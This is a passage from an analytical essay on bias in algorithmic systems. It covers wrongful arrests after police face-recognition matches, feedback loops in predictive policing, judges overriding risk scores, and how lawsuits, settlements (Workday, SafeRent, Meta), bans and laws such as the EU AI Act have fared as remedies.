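American cases show in more detail what investigators do after a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters, accused him of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. State police had run a poor-quality image from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. A detective then put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams out although she had seen only the video and had not witnessed the theft.

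The line-up added little evidence beyond the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was likely to choose him for the same reason. Even a real eyewitness can make this mistake if the person the software found looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up does.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers about the software's higher error rates for people of colour and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A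 federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These rules would probably have prevented Williams's arrest without any change to the software, provided that officers followed them. They bind only Detroit, however. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, and found that police had skipped basic checks in those cases. Two later arrests follow the same pattern:

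| Case | Software's error | What investigators could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Returned the wrong man from a poor image | His whereabouts, and whether the person viewing the line-up had seen the theft |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Returned a man who resembled the suspect | His height, weight and phone location |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Led police to a woman living in Tennessee | Whether she had been in North Dakota |

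In New York, police put Trevis Williams in a line-up after a face match, and a woman who had reported a man for exposing himself picked Williams out. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone showed that he had been miles away. Police held him for more than two days, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Fargo police suspected Lipps, a grandmother, of bank fraud, and she spent nearly six months in jail. Bank records, which police could have sought before arresting her, showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

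A more accurate algorithm might have prevented each of these arrests. But software that always returns the closest faces will return a lookalike whenever the culprit isn't in the database. Although greater accuracy reduces the number of false matches, a better algorithm with a larger database may find a closer lookalike, whom a witness would be even more likely to pick.

Some campaigners would oppose police face recognition even if it made no mistakes. Guariglia (2025) calls it too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Wrongful arrests only weakly support that position, since perfect software would not cause them. Powles and Nissenbaum offer the stronger argument that better software makes surveillance easier.

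Known cases cannot show how often a face match leads to a wrongful arrest, because they come from people who found out about the match and could prove their innocence. Detroit's review could supply better figures if the police published how many searches led to arrests, how many of those cases collapsed, and what other evidence officers had at the time. If fewer cases collapsed after 2024 with the same software, that would suggest the new procedure had worked.

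### When patrols produce the data

An investigator can in principle check a face match against other evidence, but when police act on a prediction from crime prediction software, they can change the evidence. Officers go where the records show crime, find some of the crime that happens there, and add it to the records.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records list 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south. The police have ten patrols a week, and each patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. The table compares a program that divides patrols in proportion to the records with one that sends them all to the district with more recorded crime:

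| Weeks | Recorded crimes with proportional patrols (north / south) | Recorded crimes with all patrols in the top district (north / south) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 66 / 44 | 70 / 40 |
| 10 | 120 / 80 | 160 / 40 |
| 50 | 360 / 240 | 560 / 40 |

With proportional patrols, the north keeps its 60% share of recorded crime indefinitely, and the new records seem to confirm the old ones. If all patrols go to the top district, that district's share rises to 93%. An auditor checking the forecasts against recorded crime would find both programs accurate, because the patrols create the records that match the forecasts.

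In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug crime records from Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was widespread across the city and similar among Black and White residents. But the program would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, because police had recorded most drug crimes in a few neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the program rated the places it had already chosen as even more likely to have crime.

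Drug crime is close to a worst case for feedback because officers discover most of it themselves, whereas PredPol relied mainly on crimes that victims reported. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that using victims' reports weakens the feedback but does not remove it. They also showed that when patrols are assigned based on crimes that officers discover, even a small real difference in crime between two areas can eventually send nearly all the patrols to one of them.

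Ensign and colleagues propose a technical correction that gives a crime less weight if police were likely to be in that area anyway. In the example, six patrols find six crimes in the north and four find four in the south. Dividing crimes by patrols gives one crime per patrol in both districts, so the program would send five patrols to each. This works better than making the original forecasts more accurate, which would only help the program predict where officers will record crime. The correction requires police to keep good records of where they patrolled and which crimes they discovered themselves, and it doesn't account for officers who are quicker to arrest people in one district than in the other.

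There is less evidence from actual patrols. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in Los Angeles that randomly alternated between maps made by an algorithm and by human analysts. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison useful. However, the trial only tested whether the algorithm was worse than the analysts, and both relied on past crime records. A better test of feedback would send a tenth of patrols to randomly chosen areas and compare the crime they found per hour with the program's forecast.

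### When judges overrule the score

Risk scores in court can fail in the opposite way, when people depart from the software's advice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced a score in 2002 to help judges keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent crimes out of prison. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no clear fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

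Part of the reason was that judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores. The scores were high because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges considered young defendants less to blame. A more accurate score would not have resolved this, since judges were weighing responsibility as well as risk. If judges had followed the score strictly, more young people would have gone to prison. Racial gaps in sentencing did not change clearly across the state, but they grew in the courts that appeared to use the score most.

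In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. The law made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could overrule it. Albright found that the gap between Black and White defendants in release without cash bail grew after the law took effect. Judges were more likely to overrule the default for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same moderate risk level.

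Judges in mostly White counties also followed the new default more closely. That alone could create a statewide gap even if no judge treated the two groups differently, just as pooling different jobs can make a fair employer look biased.

A more accurate score would not have removed either cause. Making the default binding would have removed both, but judges sometimes know things that the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how well judges use such knowledge in bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

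These results support restricting overrides without abolishing them. A court could test this by requiring a second judge to approve overrides in a random half of cases. If racial gaps narrowed in that half without a rise in missed court dates or new crimes, the unchecked overrides had been causing harm that no change to the score would have fixed.

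## Do lawsuits, regulators and bans do better?

Detroit's new rules on face matches came out of a lawsuit, and a federal court can enforce them. Advocates of regulation and structural critics both trust such outside pressure more than a company's own corrections. But court orders and bans can fail too, so they should be judged the same way as technical fixes, by evidence of whether they changed people's chances of getting a job, a loan or a home.

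### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to receive and sort applications, and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

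Workday replied that the discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since it does not find workers for employers. But the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.

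Lin illustrated the point with an imaginary vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy it do not know what it does, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the vendor were exempt as well, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Vendor liability matters because one vendor may screen applicants for thousands of employers and can change its product for all of them. However, a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the complaint is true, so the ruling does not show that Workday's tools discriminated.

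In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar is low at that stage and that judges look much harder at the evidence later. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the ruling unsurprising given decades of similar decisions. In June Lin let two further claims go ahead (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). One applies California law to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. The other alleges that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability.

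Lin has rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, so the case depends on disparate impact, a doctrine the federal government is abandoning. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on and cited guidance it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The suit has continued without the agency's help.

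In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

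That last argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications are rejected anyway. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, according to testimony cited in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). If a tool cut a group's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, most applicants in the group would get no offer either way, and only a comparison of rates would reveal the difference.

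Workday has a better point about the age claim. It says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over did not include it. If so, nobody has yet measured the age disparity that 15,000 people have joined the case to contest. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

Lawsuits move faster when the discrimination is written into the software. In 2023 the EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, which had asked applicants for their date of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The law firm Seyfarth points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that such a rule doesn't require AI. Other plaintiffs avoid having to prove a disparity. Applicants who sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026 argue that its rankings are credit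 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. If a court agrees, people would have a right to see and correct the data behind a score, whether or not the score was biased.

### A score that ignored who paid the rent

The case against SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords, has already changed a product. Black and Hispanic applicants in Massachusetts who used housing vouchers, a public subsidy for rent, alleged that their scores kept them out of homes they could afford. Housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, but the score did not account for this and landlords could not adjust it. If the rent were $2,000 a month, the authority would pay about $1,460 and the tenant $540, but the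 tenant's score would be the same as if she owed all of it.

SafeRent left the final decision to landlords, much as Workday leaves it to employers. The plaintiffs' lawyers and the Justice Department argued that SafeRent was still responsible because its score affected who got housing, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed, and in November 2024 the court approved a settlement of $2.275 million.

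For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers, and a landlord who wants a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024). If SafeRent wants to use a new tenant score after that, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept must validate it first, according to Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the plaintiffs. This gives the people harmed a say in choosing the auditor, which New York's hiring law does not.

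The settlement changes what landlords see, but it may not change whom they accept. They now have to judge voucher holders on their full record, and a landlord who dislikes vouchers may find another reason to refuse. Mary Louis, the lead plaintiff, had already found a different flat for $200 more. To learn whether voucher holders gained, a researcher would need acceptance rates from the same landlords before and after the change, because the score can no longer be used as evidence.

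### Meta's numerical targets

The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta went further by setting targets for results. Advertisers on Facebook choose a broad audience, but Meta's algorithms decide which members of it see the advert. The department alleged that for housing adverts those algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta paid a penalty of only $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. But it also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System and to meet targets under court supervision until 27 June 2026.

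"Variance" here has nothing to do with the usual statistical term. It measures how far the people who saw an advert differ from the people who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of eligible views − group's share of actual views|

The eligible share is the group's share of the adverts of any kind that the chosen audience saw in the previous 30 days. Suppose that share is 30% for Black users, 20% for Hispanic users, 40% for White users and 10% for everyone else. If the actual shares for a housing advert are 20%, 15%, 55% and 10%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 5 + 15 + 0), or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the advert's views to other groups to remove the gap. It does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

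The system works by changing bids. Each time a user could see an advert, Meta holds an automatic auction, and every advert's value is:

value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

If the advert is reaching too few Black users, the system can multiply the bid in auctions likely to correct this. With a bid of $2, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.01, the advert is worth 0.07 and loses to a rival worth 0.08. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the advert's value to 0.10, so it wins.

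The targets required a minimum share of housing adverts to stay within a variance of 10%, and a smaller share to stay within 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024:

| Variance limit | Target (adverts with at least 300 views) | Achieved | Target (adverts with over 1,000 views) | Achieved |
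|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated every figure, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. Guidehouse could not examine the records of real users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data of its own. Meta also proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, although the Justice Department had to agree to the choice.

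### An independent test of Meta's system

Outsiders have since checked whether the system does what the reports claim. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on for that advert. They used six adverts, including one for a hair product and one for golf, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women and mostly to White men, respectively. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

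Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This comparison has a weakness, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible shares and used the average result of the adverts with the system switched on as their baseline. Those adverts were therefore bound to look fairly close to it. But the system also made the audiences for very different products much more alike, which the choice of baseline cannot explain.

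With Meta's correction switched on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach each thousand people. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advert. Philosophers call this levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Imana and colleagues instead tried splitting an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so fairness did not require these losses.

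They also found gaps in the targets. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advert the same weight, however many views it gets. The settlement allows Meta to miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of the larger adverts, and in a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Nothing suggests that Meta exploited this, but a reviewer who checked only the agreed percentages would not have noticed if it had.

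The most useful evidence on regulation comes from job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not cover. Meta extended the system to them voluntarily, with no binding target. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no correction. This was only one advert shown to three audiences, but the company and the basic technology were the same, and the correction was strong only where a court could enforce it.

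The court's supervision ended in June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's reports dated after December 2024. The published evidence therefore covers less than half of the supervised period and none of the time since, when Meta has been free to weaken the system for housing too.

### Two lenders, one with a choice

Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, accepted a monitor without a court order. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a higher price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model.

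The monitor had the access that most auditors lack. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants and searched for a less discriminatory alternative, which is more than New York requires of any auditor. But the monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much less accurate a fairer model could be and still count as a real alternative. The lender in the earlier example faced the same question when choosing between models A, B and C. The monitorship ended in 2024 with the disagreement unresolved, because the monitor could only make recommendations and nobody else independent had the authority to decide. Upstart may have been right that the alternative would have led to more defaults.

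Massachusetts took legal action against Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest's model scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. The alleged scoring resembles that of the bank that judges people by their neighbourhood's default rate and ignores their own finances. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models for unfair disparities, adopt written controls on its use of AI and report to Campbell's office.

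If Earnest breaks the agreement, the state can take it to court, a threat that Upstart's monitor could not make. The case also shows that a state can pursue disparate impact after the federal government has stopped. But Earnest has a duty to test and report, not a target to meet as Meta had. Outsiders cannot tell whether approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers have changed unless Earnest or the state publishes them.

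### Bans and how police got around them

Lawmakers can ban a system without agreeing on how to measure its bias. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and in 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing. New Orleans restricted both technologies later that year. A ban on police face searches prevents false matches from those searches, as long as officers obey it and do not get results from someone else.

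Some police forces that were barred from running face searches got them from someone else. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022 to allow searches in violent crime cases. In 2025 the newspaper found that the city's police had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which the city's rules did not allow. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. Virginia passed a near-total ban on local police use in 2021 and replaced it with regulation a year later.

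These cases show that a ban, like a fairness target, needs someone to check compliance. A city could require police to record the source of every identification, including those from other forces and private companies, and have an outsider check a sample of case files against that record. The cases are not evidence that most bans fail, since reporters have no reason to write about officers who comply.

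Known wrongful arrests are too rare to show whether a ban has worked, because a city may record none before or after it. Researchers would learn more by comparing how often police investigate the wrong person with and without face recognition, since detectives who lose the software may rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes.

### Laws that cover whole sectors

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt to regulate such systems before they cause harm. It classes software for hiring, credit scoring and many police uses as high-risk. Makers must check their training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Act sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups, and most makers of hiring and credit software may assess their own compliance. The EU has postponed these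 duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so they have not yet changed how anyone is treated. Some bans have applied since February 2025, including one on using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

Colorado's experience has been worse. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new law is narrower and is due to take effect in January 2027. It relies mainly on notices, explanations and a chance to have a person review the decision.

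Illinois has a stronger rule. Since January 2026, employers there have been liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and they may not use postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. But the state has postponed the detailed rules on telling workers about AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about hiring software but not to audit it. It lets courts consider a company's bias tests when someone sues, which may reduce companies' fear that testing only creates evidence against them. This provision could also reward a weak audit, unless judges ask what the auditor tested.

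### How to measure what these remedies achieve

Meta's housing adverts are the best evidence that a metric works when someone can enforce it. Upstart's monitor could measure but could not force the company to act, and the dispute over the fairer model ended in stalemate. New Orleans had a binding rule but did not check compliance well enough to stop the alerts. Three cases cannot establish a general law, and Meta's may make metrics backed by enforcement look more effective than they are. The company helped negotiate its targets after the settlement and then beat every one, so they may have been easy to meet.

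Even Meta's figures cover only who saw an advert. Nobody knows whether more Black families rented or bought homes as a result. For SafeRent, Earnest and the cities with bans, there is no published comparison of how people fared before and after.

The Workday case could supply a model for such a comparison, because some employers switched the disputed features on and others did not. A researcher could calculate:

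effect of the tool = change in the gap between groups at employers that switched it on − change in the gap at employers that did not

Suppose the gap between White and Black applicants' interview rates rose from 4 to 7 percentage points at the first set of employers and from 4 to 5 at the second. The tool's estimated effect would be 2 points. Employers might switch a tool on because applications are surging, which could itself widen the gap, so the researcher would also need to check that the gap had followed similar trends in both sets beforehand. The same method could estimate the effect of a remedy. A researcher could compare how the gap between applicants with and without vouchers changed among landlords who had relied on SafeRent's score and among landlords who had never used it.

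Researchers could test, without anyone's permission, whether Meta's correction has outlasted the court's supervision. Each advert in the experiment by Imana and colleagues had a budget of $20, so repeating all 36 pairs would cost at most $1,440. If adverts labelled as housing still reached balanced audiences, the correction would have lasted, but if their audiences were now skewed like those of the job and credit adverts, Meta would have weakened it after the supervision ended.
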